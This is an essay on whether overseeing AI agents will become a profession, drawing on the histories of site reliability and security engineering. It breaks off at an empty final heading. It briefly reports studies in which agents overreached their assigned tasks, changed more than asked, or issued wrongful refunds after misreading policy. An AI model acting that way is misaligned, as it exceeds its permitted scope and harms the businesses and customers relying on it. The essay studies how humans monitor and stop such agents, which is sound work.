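# Will overseeing AI agents become a profession, as site reliability and security engineering did?

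## What a profession is and what overseeing AI agents involves

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools to do things like open files, run commands, browse websites or make payments. Agent oversight means monitoring, approving, correcting and stopping agents while they are in use, and learning from their failures. Site reliability engineering, which keeps large online services running, and security engineering, which protects computer systems from attack, both grew from scattered duties into recognized careers. The question is whether agent oversight will do the same.

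People already oversee AI agents at work, but there is no agreed job for doing so, and it is unclear whether the work will become a profession. CNA's *More Singapore workers managing bots as firms ramp up AI use* (2026) describes workers who increasingly manage agents. In *Should bosses be paid less for managing AI bots?*, Clark (2026) notes that companies have long tied managers' pay to the size of their workforce, and asks what happens when that workforce consists of agents. Both pieces concern workers and bosses whose responsibilities have grown to include agents. Plenty of work grows for decades without becoming a profession, and software may take over some of this work.

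### An overseer's day

Suppose an online retailer runs forty agents that answer customers and issue refunds, and one employee is responsible for them all. She starts her day by deciding what an agent may do without asking (read an order, refund up to $50), what it must ask about (a larger refund) and what it may never do (change a customer's bank details). Software practitioners already set such limits on the agents that write their code. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115. Among those who answered the questions on permissions, 98.1% were more comfortable granting read-only access, 61.7% would never let an agent see sensitive data, and 56.1% would never grant it administrator rights over the machine.

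Next, she handles approvals. When an agent wants to refund $400, she opens the order, compares it with the request and decides. Writing rules in advance does not eliminate this work. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Salerno et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which participants supervised the same simulated day of agent actions under one of three arrangements: they approved every action themselves, a model screened the actions and passed them the doubtful ones, or they set four standing rules before the agent began. The screening model let 8 actions through and escalated 10, including all 7 that went beyond the assigned task. Participants who could set rules mostly chose "ask", so they still had to make those decisions during the day, and their rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. People had explicitly approved most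 of the actions that overreached. One plausible explanation is approval fatigue, the decline in attention of people who must approve many mostly harmless requests.

In quieter hours the overseer reads logs, the records of what each agent did, and looks for patterns that no single request would reveal, such as five agents that each refunded the same customer once. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and only 20% reported logging or auditing what the agents did. Yet 67.0% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents check an agent's logs, reasoning trace or sequence of actions when they review its work. The two figures probably reflect different habits, since a developer can glance at a trace while a task runs without saving it. An overseer responsible for forty agents needs saved records that she can search a week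 later.

Escalations interrupt this work when an agent reaches a case it cannot settle or a colleague flags something odd. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted the agent to ask before touching live systems or code that mattered for security, and 57% wanted it to stop when their instructions were ambiguous.

Sometimes she has to stop an agent. If one misreads the returns policy and starts refunding every order from a single afternoon, she cuts its access to the payment system, halts it, and works out which refunds the company can reverse. The developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed stepped in mainly because an agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Fewer (34%) had stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. After a serious failure, she writes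 a postmortem, an account of what happened, why the permissions allowed it and what the company should change.

This work is demanding, even for people who watch a single agent alongside their other work. In that survey, 63% of developers rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding, although 83% agreed that agents had reduced their workload. Half of all respondents reported both.

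### The user and the overseer

Nearly all of that evidence comes from developers who watch their own agents. A developer sets the task, knows what a good result looks like and is responsible for one piece of work. The retailer's employee who oversees forty agents, by contrast, gave them few of their instructions, cannot follow any one of them closely and is responsible for how the whole group behaves.

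*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, gives the most developed account of this difference. It separates a task layer (the AI system, the people who use it and the organization around them) from an oversight layer that monitors the task layer and intervenes in it. The oversight layer may need three kinds of overseer. Real-time overseers correct or stop individual outputs before they do harm. Systemic overseers look at the system's behaviour over many cases, and redesign or retrain it. Compliance overseers enforce legal and contractual duties.

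These are roles, and one person may hold several. A radiologist who corrects an AI tool's reading of a scan is both a user and a real-time overseer. A clinical safety officer who watches for a slow decline in the tool's accuracy across many patients is only an overseer. If a separate occupation forms, it will more plausibly involve the safety officer's kind of work, since whoever uses the agent can do the radiologist's kind. Gaube and colleagues add that real-time oversight may not be feasible for systems in which many agents interact, which would shift more of the work to setting limits in advance.

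They insist that an organization has to assign people to oversight and train them. They also want four things in writing.

- Composition: whether one person or a team oversees the system, and whether they all work for one organization.
- Competence: the technical knowledge and the knowledge of the field that the job requires.
- Authority: what overseers may do without asking anyone, such as halting the system.
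- Responsibility: which duties fall to them, at what threshold they must act, and to whom they pass a case they cannot resolve.

The items depend on each other. An overseer who has responsibility but no authority risks becoming a scapegoat, a danger that Gaube and colleagues take from earlier research on automation. When they applied their template to hiring software, they found two formally designated overseers and a risk that responsibility would diffuse between them. They also tried it on air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. These exercises show that the template helps people notice gaps in a plan, but not that overseers who follow the plan catch more failures.

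### Occupations, disciplines and professions

An occupation is any kind of work that people do for a living. A discipline is a recognized field of work with its own methods, texts and job titles, which anyone may practise. A profession is a discipline that also sets standards of competence and conduct for its members, and that outsiders trust to judge its members' work. Kirkpatrick, Aulakh and Muzio (2021), in *The Evolution of Professionalism as a Mode of Regulation*, describe this arrangement as a bargain in which members keep control over how they define, perform and evaluate their work, and in return commit to serving the public. This control covers both who may enter the profession and how its members behave.

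Credentials belong to the first part. A certification is a voluntary credential, usually earned by examination, that employers may ask for, while a license is legal permission that a person must have to do the work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certifications and licenses* distinguishes the two by issuer, with non-governmental bodies issuing certifications and government agencies awarding licenses. Both expire unless renewed, as the Bureau notes in its analysis of the 2018 data.

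Neither credential is rare enough to mark out a profession. In 2018, 43.7 million people in the United States, about 24% of the workforce, held at least one of them, according to Bureau figures cited by Kirkpatrick and colleagues. So even if employers came to want a certificate in agent oversight, it would not settle whether the work is a profession.

### Two accounts of how professions form

Sociologists have argued for decades over what makes an occupation a profession. In *The Professionalization of Everyone?*, Wilensky (1964) examined the history of eighteen occupations and found a typical order of events. People begin to do the work full time, a training school opens, and teachers and practitioners form an association. The association then campaigns for a license that protects the work by law, and finally adopts a formal code of ethics.

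Wilensky did not mean this sequence as a recipe, though readers often treat it as one. He objected to calling every occupation with a certificate or a license a profession. He emphasized autonomous expertise and a service ideal. Autonomous expertise means that practitioners work by their own judgment, based on knowledge outsiders lack. A service ideal means that they put the client's or the public's interest ahead of profit when the two conflict. He expected very few occupations to reach the authority of medicine or law. In *This Week's Citation Classic* (1980), he recalled his astonishment at how many leaders of professional associations had read the article and asked him to solve their problem of status.

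Wilensky surveyed 490 professors, lawyers and engineers and concluded that working inside a bureaucracy may weaken the service ideal more than it threatens autonomy. An overseer of AI agents usually works for the firm that profits from them. On Wilensky's evidence, the firm might leave her quite free to choose her methods while weakening her willingness to halt profitable work.

The other finding is that an occupation has a weak claim to exclusive authority if its knowledge is too general, because laypeople then share it, or too narrow, because it is then, in Wilensky's words, "easily programmed". A model can already do part of the work of overseeing agents by sorting routine permission requests from doubtful ones, as in the experiment with the simulated day. An occupation that consisted mainly of approving requests would therefore rest on knowledge that is too narrow.

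Andrew Abbott, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, gave the main rival account in his 1988 book *The System of Professions*. He had applied the idea to American and English lawyers in an earlier article, *Jurisdictional Conflicts* (online 2018), where he argued that control of work is central and that competition between professions therefore decides their history. Professions compete for jurisdiction, which is an occupation's accepted claim to handle a kind of problem. Licenses and ethics codes do little to set professions apart, since beauticians are licensed and estate agents have ethics codes, as Abbott remarks in a passage quoted in *The professions as an object of study* (2008). Abstract knowledge does set them apart, because it lets them redefine problems and take over new ones, as medicine did with alcoholism, obesity and hyperactivity in children.

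Contests over jurisdiction can end with one profession taking over another's work, as psychotherapists did with some of the clergy's, or in a settlement, such as the one between lawyers and accountants. Both examples come from *The system of professions*, a 2019 review of Abbott's book from the field of information work. New technology often starts these contests by weakening an existing claim or creating work that nobody yet controls. A task can also lose status after a profession wins it. Librarians once treated cataloguing as an esoteric skill, but after they codified it, the work passed to clerical staff.

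Suppose that overseers of agents found an association next year and start a certificate. Wilensky would see progress through the usual steps toward a profession, with most of them still to come. Abbott would ask who controls the agents' permissions and the off switch. If security teams control the permissions and reliability engineers control the off switch, the association's members would have no work under their own control. Overseers could also gain control of the work without a school, license or code, if neighbouring occupations neglect it and the overseers' knowledge carries over from one kind of agent to the next. Counting full-time jobs and courses would test Wilensky's account, while tracking which team is called when an agent fails would test Abbott's.

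Neither Wilensky's sequence nor Abbott's theory is much use for forecasting. Wilensky reconstructed his sequence from completed histories, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues caution that not every occupation follows a standard path. The 2019 reviewer found Abbott's theory useful for seeing where occupations will compete, but too intricate to predict which will win.

### Seven forces to look for

The histories of reliability, security and safety engineering are a better guide if one knows what to look for. Wilensky's milestones and Abbott's contests suggest some of the forces described below, and engineers' practical habits suggest others.

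1. A public disaster, which makes a neglected problem visible and gives its specialists a hearing.
2. A founding text that names the work and sets out methods others can copy.
3. A job title with a budget, so that someone does the work full time and can spend money on it.
4. An association or a conference, where practitioners from rival firms compare notes.
5. A credential that employers recognize.
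6. An incident practice, meaning a settled routine for investigating failures and sharing what they teach.
7. Outside demand, when a law, a large buyer or an insurer insists that qualified people do the work.

The signs of a profession do not deserve equal weight. Practitioners can write a book, hold a conference or issue a certificate largely on their own initiative. In the United States, one directory that Kirkpatrick and colleagues used listed 1,456 certification programmes in 2008 and 3,806 in 2016, although better record-keeping explains part of the rise. A new credential is therefore weak evidence that a profession is forming.

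A budget and outside demand are harder to get, because someone else has to pay for the work or require it. Governments are more willing to require it than one might expect. When the choice is between no licensing and full licensing, legislators tend to choose full licensing because they fear that an unlicensed practitioner will hurt someone, even where the danger is remote. They seldom repeal it. Over forty years, American states succeeded in abolishing a licensing requirement only eight times, and they reversed some of those decisions.

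## How site reliability engineering became a discipline

Site reliability engineering (SRE) began as a way to run growing software services without hiring ever more systems administrators. Companies had traditionally employed developers to write software and administrators to keep it running. As a service attracted more users, more things broke, and the company hired more administrators. Developers also wanted to release new features, while administrators, who were paged when something failed, wanted as little change as possible because most outages follow a change. Ben Treynor Sloss, who founded Google's reliability team, writes in the introductory chapter of the company's 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering* that administrators responded by adding reviews before each launch, and developers relabelled their launches as minor updates to avoid the reviews.

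Treynor Sloss joined Google in 2003 to run a "Production Team" of seven engineers. He had worked only in software, and he defines site reliability engineering as "what happens when you ask a software engineer to design an operations team". The team's members would write programs to do what administrators did by hand. Half or slightly more of them came through Google's usual hiring process for software engineers. The rest nearly met the requirements for that job and had skills that most developers lacked, usually in networking or the internals of the Unix operating system.

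Google had a financial reason to try this. Petoff, Google's head of SRE training, recalls that the company was growing so fast that recruiting enough administrators would have been too expensive and perhaps impossible (*The Origins of SRE from the Director of SRE Education at Google*). So Google created and funded the full-time job years before the discipline had a conference or a textbook, without a disaster or law prompting it.

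### Limits on operational work

The new engineers could easily have ended up doing the same work as system administrators, so Google capped operational work (answering tickets, being on call, doing manual tasks) at 50% of their time and reserved the rest for building software. Managers measure how each team spends its hours. When a team exceeds the cap, managers send bugs and tickets back to the developers, or add developers to the on-call rota, until the load falls, so developers who write fragile software end up looking after it themselves.

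The cap probably raised the job's standing considerably. Reliability engineers reduce their work to rules, as librarians did with cataloguing, but they hand it to software they write rather than to clerical staff, and they have protected time to write more. Their skills also stay close enough to developers' that people can move between the two jobs.

A second limit is on the number of events in an on-call shift, which lasts eight to twelve hours. Google aims for at most two per shift on average, so that the engineer has time to restore the service, clean up and write a postmortem. Engineers who handle more than that are too busy to learn from what went wrong, but if there is consistently less than one event per shift, keeping someone on call is a waste of time.

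An overseer of AI agents may face far more interruptions than a site reliability engineer, but approving a refund takes much less time than repairing an outage, so there is no reason to copy the limit of two. An employer could still use the same method, working out how many cases one person can investigate properly and treating anything above that as a fault in the system.

Google also prepares engineers for emergencies with playbooks, which are written steps for diagnosing and fixing known problems. It reports that engineers make repairs roughly three times as fast with playbooks as by improvising, but the chapter gives no data for this figure, so it is best read as an experienced team's estimate. Engineers also rehearse by acting out a past outage, in an exercise called the Wheel of Misfortune, and by breaking real systems in disaster drills, which they stop if users start to notice. According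 to InfoQ's *Too Big to Fail* (2015), the role-playing has uncovered several real bugs.

### The error budget

Limits on workload did not settle the quarrel over releases. For that, Google used the error budget, the amount of failure a service is allowed in a period. The managers of a product choose a target for availability, and the budget is what remains:

error budget = 1 − availability target

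An availability target of 99.9% allows 43.2 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, and a target of 99.99% allows 4.32 minutes. If a faulty release takes the service down for half an hour, the developers have 13.2 minutes left for the month under the first target, but have used up almost seven months' allowance under the second. An engineer paged at night can hardly find and fix a fault in 4.32 minutes, so the stricter target in practice requires software that detects and reverses bad releases automatically.

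Google usually counts failed requests instead of minutes of downtime, because a service that runs in many parts of the world is rarely down everywhere at once. *Embracing Risk*, another chapter of Google's book, gives the example of a service that receives 2.5 million requests a day, which can fail 250 of them and still meet a target of 99.99%.

Site reliability engineers accept some failure because eliminating the last fraction of a percent is expensive and users cannot notice the difference. Users' phones and home networks fail more often than the service does. For a service that earns $1 million, raising availability from 99.9% to 99.99% adds about $900 in revenue, so the improvement makes sense only if it costs less than that.

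Once reliability engineers and developers accept the reliability target, the engineers no longer aim for zero outages, and the developers know how much risk they can still take. When the error budget runs low, the developers themselves ask for more testing, because another failure would delay their launch.

An error budget works best where failures are tolerable and roughly alike. Treynor Sloss exempts pacemakers and anti-lock brakes from the rule that 100% is the wrong reliability target. *Embracing Risk* compares two faults in an app that stores contacts. The first stops profile pictures from loading, and the second shows a user a stranger's private contacts. Google would consider it right to take the whole service down for the second. Some of the mistakes an agent could make are like that second fault. The retailer might tolerate one wrong $20 refund in a thousand, but not one wrongly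 changed bank account in a thousand. An overseer could use an error budget for the refunds but would need a stricter rule for the accounts.

### Who can stop a release

When a team has used up its error budget, it is supposed to stop releasing new features until the service recovers. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) illustrates this rule with an imaginary game service. If the service has exceeded its budget over the preceding four weeks, the team halts all changes except security fixes and the most urgent repairs. If a single incident uses more than 20% of the budget, the team must hold a postmortem and commit to at least one top-priority fix. The chief technology officer decides any disagreement about the calculation or what it requires.

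The last clause matters because reliability engineers do not manage the developers. A freeze hurts a product team that has promised a feature by a certain date, and the team's managers judge it largely on how fast it ships. Treynor Sloss concedes that developers might not accept a freeze for the rest of a quarter unless their own management mandates it. *Embracing Risk* also concedes that developers police themselves only if the reliability team has the authority to stop launches.

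Google also leaves room for judgement. In a Google Cloud example, one outage uses 70% of a 30-day budget and, together with background errors, pushes the service over its limit. If the reliability engineers judge that kind of fault to be rare enough or well enough contained, the policy requires nothing further, because it is designed to favour fast development. The budget still gives the engineers a number that everyone accepted in advance and a senior person to appeal to, which is much of what Gaube and colleagues want employers to write down for overseers of AI.

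### DevOps and the blameless postmortem

Others besides Google were trying to end the conflict between developers and administrators. In 2009 John Allspaw gave a talk on how the two groups could cooperate to release software more than ten times a day. The talk excited Patrick Debois, who had been trying to interest people in the subject. Nobody had come to a session he tried to run at a conference in 2008. Late in 2009 he organized a two-day meeting in Ghent, which he called DevOpsDays, from "development" and "operations". Fewer than 50 people came, but several went home and started similar meetings in their own countries, according to a history for IT Revolution (2012) by John Willis, who attended.

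DevOps spread without a founding text. Debois refused to write a manifesto because he thought it would limit the idea, according to a summary of his talk, *Patrick Debois on 5 Years of DevOps*. Willis admitted in 2012 that the term had no good canonical definition, which was why so many people could say they had been doing it for years. But this openness also let people confuse the practice with the tools for automating releases, as Debois noticed. Site reliability engineering spread less widely at first, but it came with duties and limits that employers could copy.

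Allspaw also shaped how both groups investigate failure. In 2012, while working at the online marketplace Etsy, he explained its blameless postmortems in a post that he later republished (Kitchen Soap's *Learning from Failure at Etsy*). He took the ideas from accident research, especially that of Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel. Dekker uses the term "Bad Apple Theory" for the belief that an organization can eliminate error by removing careless people. Allspaw objects to this approach because engineers who expect punishment leave out details, so managers learn less about how the work really happens and someone else eventually repeats the failure.

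Under this method, the person who made the mistake has to recount what she did and when, what effects she saw, what she expected, what she had assumed, and how she understood events at the time. If she deleted the wrong database, an investigator who blames carelessness and looks no further has only what accident researchers call the first story. The second story might be that two databases had nearly identical names and that the deletion tool required no confirmation. Allspaw wants to know why the action made sense to her when she took it. She is not punished, but he expects her to take responsibility by helping to devise the remedies and teaching colleagues how to avoid the same mistake.

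Google's chapter *Postmortem Culture* cites Allspaw's post, traces the blameless approach to healthcare and avionics, and describes a routine for applying it. Teams decide in advance what triggers a postmortem, such as any data loss or an outage longer than a set time. Senior engineers review the draft, and the team then shares it as widely as it can. At a company meeting in 2014, an engineer described how his release had taken down a critical service for four minutes before he reversed it. The audience applauded, and colleagues had already given him two small bonuses for his quick response. Google credits this culture with fewer outages but publishes no comparison to support the claim.

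### HealthCare.gov

Reliability engineers got their public demonstration in autumn 2013, after the US government opened HealthCare.gov on 1 October. The website let people in states without their own insurance marketplace buy health cover. *Obama's Trauma Team* (Brill, 2014), published in *Time*, reported that more than two weeks later only three in ten visitors could get onto the site. The people who ran it had no dashboard showing how it was performing. One member of the rescue team later recalled that in the early days they often learned of problems from CNN.

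Mikey Dickerson, a site reliability engineer at Google, came to lead that team. Colleagues had already built a dashboard in about five hours on their first night. They then cached frequently used data so the site didn't have to query the main database each time, and the average page load time fell from eight seconds to two. Dickerson held two short meetings a day and posted rules on the wall. The rules said that nobody should use the meetings to shift blame, that the people who knew most should speak regardless of rank, and that everyone should focus on problems that could hurt the site within a day or two. When an engineer volunteered that he had probably caused a brief outage, Dickerson demanded a round of applause for him.

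By 1 December the site was up 95% of the time, compared with 43% at the start of November, and the share of clicks that produced an error had fallen from 6% to 0.5%. The HHS Office of Inspector General (2017), which audits the US health department, gives similar figures for uptime (42%, rising to over 90%) but credits a wider range of causes. It says that civil servants, contractors and the outside experts worked as one team regardless of employer, and that the agency hired a contractor to coordinate them and postponed features that could wait. The engineers also installed more powerful hardware. Because these changes were made together, nobody can separate the effect of Google's methods from the effects of the rest.

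The Inspector General considered the lack of clear leadership the most critical cause of the breakdown. Dickerson's team had the backing of the White House, so the rescue is better evidence that skilled engineers can succeed when they have authority than that skill alone is enough.

The Healthcare.gov crisis could still make site reliability engineering famous because people with the right experience were available within days. Google had been training reliability engineers for ten years by then. Dickerson told the story to fellow practitioners the next year under the title *How Silicon Valley's SREs Saved Healthcare.gov*. In August 2014 President Obama founded the US Digital Service to try the same approach on other government problems and put Dickerson in charge. Nearly two years later it had about 150 people, according to the abstract of Dickerson's *Government Needs SRE*.

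### A conference, a book and a job title

By May 2014 Google's team of seven engineers had grown to more than 1,200, according to the speaker's biography for Treynor's *Keys to SRE* (2014). He gave that talk at the first SREcon, a one-day conference in Santa Clara, which filled up. USENIX, an association for people who work on computing systems, organized it. The programme chairs came from Google, Dropbox and Facebook. USENIX's *SREcon14* notes that some companies called the same work production engineering. Facebook was one of them. People at rival firms evidently recognized that they faced similar problems, even when their job titles differed.

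*Site Reliability Engineering* came out in 2016, thirteen years after the work began, and gave other employers a description of the job that they could copy. Treynor Sloss wrote in it that little information existed on how to build and manage such a team, and that he hoped the book would help.

In *SLO Adoption and Usage in Site Reliability Engineering*, McCoy and Forsgren (2020) surveyed 572 people with an interest in development and operations, and 43% reported that their organization had an SRE team. More than half of those teams were under three years old. Teams were more common at big companies, with 64% of respondents at firms with 10,000 or more employees reporting one, compared with 32% at firms with 100 or fewer. Google and the publisher O'Reilly ran the survey together. People who answer such a survey are more likely than most to have heard of SRE, so 43% is probably too high for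 companies in general.

Certificates played little part in this growth. Petoff advises newcomers to learn a programming language such as Go or Python, use version control and script repetitive tasks, and she mentions no credential. The DevOps Institute, which published her piece, inserted an advertisement for its own SRE certifications below that advice, but certificates followed demand for the job. No license was needed. Employers had less need of an outside body to vouch for competence because they could test a candidate's programming themselves and because a website's failures show up quickly in its measurements.

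Site reliability engineering is a discipline but not a profession in the full sense. It has methods, texts, a conference and a job title, but no body that admits members or punishes them for misconduct. It matches only the start of Wilensky's typical sequence, in which people begin doing the work full time. Abbott's account fits better, because reliability engineers took over work that had belonged to administrators and, at firms that follow Google's model, also gained a say over when developers may release.

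### How much Google explains

Google staff wrote most of this history and had an interest in how it was told, but their explanation has some merit. Treynor Sloss coined the name, Google published the fullest description of the job, and former employees took its methods elsewhere. Dickerson, for example, expanded the HealthCare.gov team mostly with people he knew from Google.

But Google's example explains only part of the spread of site reliability engineering. Allspaw published Etsy's method of investigating failures four years before Google's book came out. DevOps grew out of small meetings in Europe and America, and Facebook had its own name for the job. Google gave the solution a name and a manual, but all these firms ran large online services that changed constantly. They would have had to address the conflict between releasing changes and repairing failures even if Google had kept its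 methods secret.

Google could also afford reliability engineering more easily than most companies. It recruited reliability engineers from the same pool as its developers, and Treynor Sloss admits that the high standard made hiring constantly difficult. A small firm may have no engineers to spare for a separate team, which would explain much of the gap between large and small companies.

Companies could adopt the SRE title more easily than the practice. A company can rename its operations team without changing the team's work, workload or authority. McCoy and Forsgren did not define "SRE team", so their 43% may include any number of renamed teams. The respondents' other answers suggest that the practice lagged behind. Only 46% used service level objectives, the reliability targets from which a team calculates its error budget, and 40% used blameless postmortems. More than half of those with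 targets rarely or never reviewed them.

McCoy and Forsgren ran the survey partly because organizations kept asking why they had not seen the benefits that Google's books describe. They suspect that many do not know where to start and that some lack executive support. O'Reilly's *How to Use Error Budgets* warns that the approach can shock people and often clashes with how a company already plans its work. Of the respondents with targets, 12% had set their strictest one at 100%, which misses the central idea because it leaves no error budget.

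## How computer security became a profession

Security specialists find it harder than reliability engineers to prove they are good at their job. A website's failures show up in its measurements within minutes, but a company that nobody has broken into may be well defended or merely lucky. *Reflecting on the Internet Worm at 35* (2023), by a professor at CERIAS, Purdue University's security research centre, states that the field still lacks useful metrics of its own progress. Employers therefore needed other grounds for trusting the people they hired. Security managers at banks and manufacturers offered them a certificate, while hackers, many of whom had learned by breaking into systems, offered public demonstrations.

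### Security managers form an association

Corporate security work began as a minor administrative job. Ross (2019), in *Fifty Years of Information Security*, recalls that he audited a Wall Street bank's computer security, found it inadequate and was given the job of fixing it. For a few months he was the only person in American banking with such a job. His main task was to hand out user names and passwords, which he stored unencrypted in case people forgot them. He and his peers soon gained a say in policy and purchasing, and he suspects that well-publicized frauds were a large part of the reason. These included the Equity Funding scandal of 1973, in which an insurer's staff used computers to help create fake insurance policies, and Stanley Rifkin's theft from Security Pacific Bank.

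Auditors of computer systems had organized earlier. Their association, which later became ISACA, incorporated in Los Angeles in 1969 but stalled in 1971 after most of its board resigned. New officers revived it in 1972. In 1973, the year the Equity Funding scandal made computer auditing urgent, it held its first conference and launched a journal.

Security managers followed in the same city in 1984, when Sandra Lambert and Nancy King founded the Information Systems Security Association (ISSA) after two years of preparation, according to its founding chapter, ISSA-LA. Lambert created the security function at Security Pacific, the bank that Rifkin robbed. Hal Tipton, the first director of computer security at the manufacturer Rockwell International, was president of ISSA from 1987 to 1989. He then co-founded the organization that certifies security specialists, according to iTnews' *Hal Tipton,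 Father of CISSP, dies at 89*.

### A certificate before a degree

That organization, now called ISC2, grew out of a workshop that Idaho State University hosted in 1986 for six other bodies interested in making computer security a profession. They wanted a certification confirming that practitioners had the field's common knowledge, values and ethics. According to Idaho State University (2009), they also wanted security staff to report directly to senior management instead of the information technology department. In Abbott's terms, they were claiming jurisdiction over a problem that belonged to that department.

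Participants at a 1988 conference at the university agreed to form a consortium. That November, the computer security group of the Data Processing Management Association also brought several organizations together for the same purpose, and ISC2 became a non-profit corporation in 1989. Its founding bodies included the National Security Agency and the federal standards institute, so the certificate had supporters in government long before any government office required it.

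The founders next set out what a practitioner should know, finishing the first version of their "common body of knowledge" in 1992. In 1994 they launched an examined credential, the Certified Information Systems Security Professional (CISSP). Newcomers needed existing holders to vouch for them, so the consortium waived the examination for people with years of relevant experience, according to Idaho State University. About 500 applied and 300 qualified. ISC2's *30 year anniversary of CISSP* (2024) gives a first-year total of nearly 50 credential holders. The smaller figure may leave out the people who skipped the examination, but neither account explains the difference.

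Security had an association, a certificate and a chief officer before it had a degree, whereas in Wilensky's typical sequence a training school opens before practitioners form an association. Purdue started the first security degree programme in 2000. CERIAS recounts that until the late 1990s many people thought security was a matter of careful housekeeping and not a valid field of study.

In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out design principles that security engineers still use. One is least privilege, which means giving a program or person only the access the task requires. The retailer's overseer applies it when she lets an agent read orders but not change bank details. Security already had jobs and examinations by the time Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* (2001) helped to consolidate the discipline for students and practitioners. The book treated badly designed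 incentives and careless procedures, as well as weak codes, as causes of failure.

### The first chief information security officer

In June 1994 Citicorp discovered that thieves had broken into the system its corporate customers used to move money. The thieves illegally transferred around $11 million, according to SecurityWeek, and the bank recovered all but $400,000. Citicorp did not announce the theft. The public learned of it when the FBI sought to extradite the main suspect, Vladimir Levin, from Britain.

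A recruiter then called Steve Katz, who ran information security at Morgan Guaranty, another New York bank. Katz recalled that his new employers told him he had "a blank check to set up anything you want" (Morgan, 2020, *Backstory of the World's First Chief Information Security Officer*). His instructions when he took the post in 1995 were to build the best security department in the world and to limit the damage from the theft (interview with SC Media, *Listen*). He is usually credited as the first person to hold the title of chief information security officer.

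People like Lambert, Ross and Katz were already doing this job before the break-in at Citicorp, which brought it more seniority and money. A 2019 ISSA-LA conference biography describes Lambert as director of information security at Security Pacific and Citibank, while ISSA-LA used the title "CISO" for the same posts in 2025.

Katz's contribution was to describe the work in terms that directors cared about. He maintained that security was a way of managing business risk, not an end in itself, and would have preferred the title "chief information risk officer", according to ISC2's obituary. Abbott thought this kind of redefinition let professions take over new problems. Describing the work as managing the risk of losing $11 million gave a specialist a reason to address the board that expertise in passwords did not. In 1997 Katz told Congress that the main product banks offer is trust (Katz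 (1997), in *1997 Congressional Hearings*). After his death, FS-ISAC (2023) recalled that he had played a pivotal part in founding the organization, through which financial firms share information about threats.

### The Morris worm and the fight over disclosure

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine across the internet. Probably fewer than 100,000 computers were connected at the time, and no earlier security incident had been as large. Academic security researchers had concentrated on cryptography, on proving programs correct and on blocking hidden channels for leaking data. The worm spread through ordinary weaknesses, such as software flaws and machines set up to trust one another too readily, which suggested that computer security was a wider subject than they had assumed.

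The worm also showed that administrators at different institutions had no settled way to warn each other. Within weeks, the US Defense Department's research agency established a Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University. Administrators could report an attack or flaw to CERT, whose staff worked with software makers and published advisories. The worm did not cause the drive for a certificate, which had begun two years earlier.

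Many readers found CERT's advisories too vague to use. In November 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a public mailing list where anyone could describe a flaw without waiting for someone to approve or edit the message. Its first archived post concerned a recent CERT advisory, and a University of Florida mathematician thanked the sender for leaving out the "legal noise". Goerzen and Coleman, in *From subversives to CEOs*, found people posting to the list from NASA and the research organization MITRE, alongside hackers with addresses such as crimelab.com.

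Bugtraq became a centre of the full disclosure movement. According to a critic's summary in USENIX's *Network Police Blotter*, the movement's supporters argued that publishing a flaw in detail taught programmers to avoid similar mistakes and forced the software's maker to fix it. Some also published a working attack program to prove the flaw was serious. Administrators could use what was published to test and protect their own machines, but attackers could use it too, and opponents likened the pressure on software makers to extortion.

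Full disclosure helped hackers who wanted work. Someone with no degree or respectable employer could post a flaw to Bugtraq, where other people could check it. These posts were evidence of skill that a certificate could not provide.

### How hackers became employable

Skill alone did not make hackers trustworthy. The 1986 hacker manifesto, *The Conscience of a Hacker*, presented curiosity as the hacker's real crime. Runestone Academy's teaching text *Hacker Culture* still recommends it as a glimpse of how early hackers reasoned. The manifesto gave hackers a shared identity but gave employers no reason to hire them. In the early 1990s, prominent computer scientists compared hiring hackers to employing burglars as bank guards, as Goerzen recounts in his essay in *The Practices and Politics of Cybersecurity Expertise* (Slayton, Muller and colleagues, 2024).

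Matt Goerzen and Gabriella Coleman conducted dozens of interviews and studied the archives to find out how this changed. In *Wearing Many Hats*, they credit full disclosure combined with a deliberate effort to change the hacker's public image. A security specialist who was present for much of the period thinks they captured it well, and objects only that they understate early activists' concern with surveillance (Shostack + Friends Blog's *Wearing Many Hats*).

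Part of this effort was a new vocabulary. A "white hat" hacker reported flaws so that others could fix them, and a "black hat" exploited them for gain or mischief. "Gray hat" covered people in between, who might publish an attack tool to expose a weakness even though criminals could use it. The label let hackers remain independent of software companies without accepting that they were criminals. By April 2000, candidates for security credentials were studying these hackers. *Which Hat Is DilDog Wearing?* (Shaw, 2000), a paper written for a security certification, discusses which category the Boston hacker group L0pht belonged in.

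Microsoft was the hackers' favourite target. In March 1997 a programmer named Jeremy Allison released a tool that let anyone with administrator access extract a list of scrambled passwords from Windows NT, which Microsoft was selling as a secure system. Microsoft denied that this was a security flaw. L0phtCrack, a program from the hacker group L0pht, recovered passwords from such lists and made the weakness hard to dismiss. That summer Microsoft employees had dinner in Las Vegas with three of their fiercest critics. One critic called the dinner a good first effort, but L0pht's Peiter Zatko, known as Mudge, said he had almost walked out after seven minutes. In 1998 another group, the Cult of the Dead Cow, released a tool for controlling Windows machines remotely and used the press coverage to embarrass Microsoft.

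Bill Gates's memo on "trustworthy computing" in January 2002 made security Microsoft's highest priority. The company then hired people from the hacker scene, including Window Snyder, who started a conference where hackers could address Microsoft's engineers. Goerzen and Coleman see the memo as a result of the long campaign, which surely helped. But they relied heavily on participants' memories, and worms such as Code Red and Nimda had also done great damage to Microsoft's customers in 2001.

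### L0pht at the Senate

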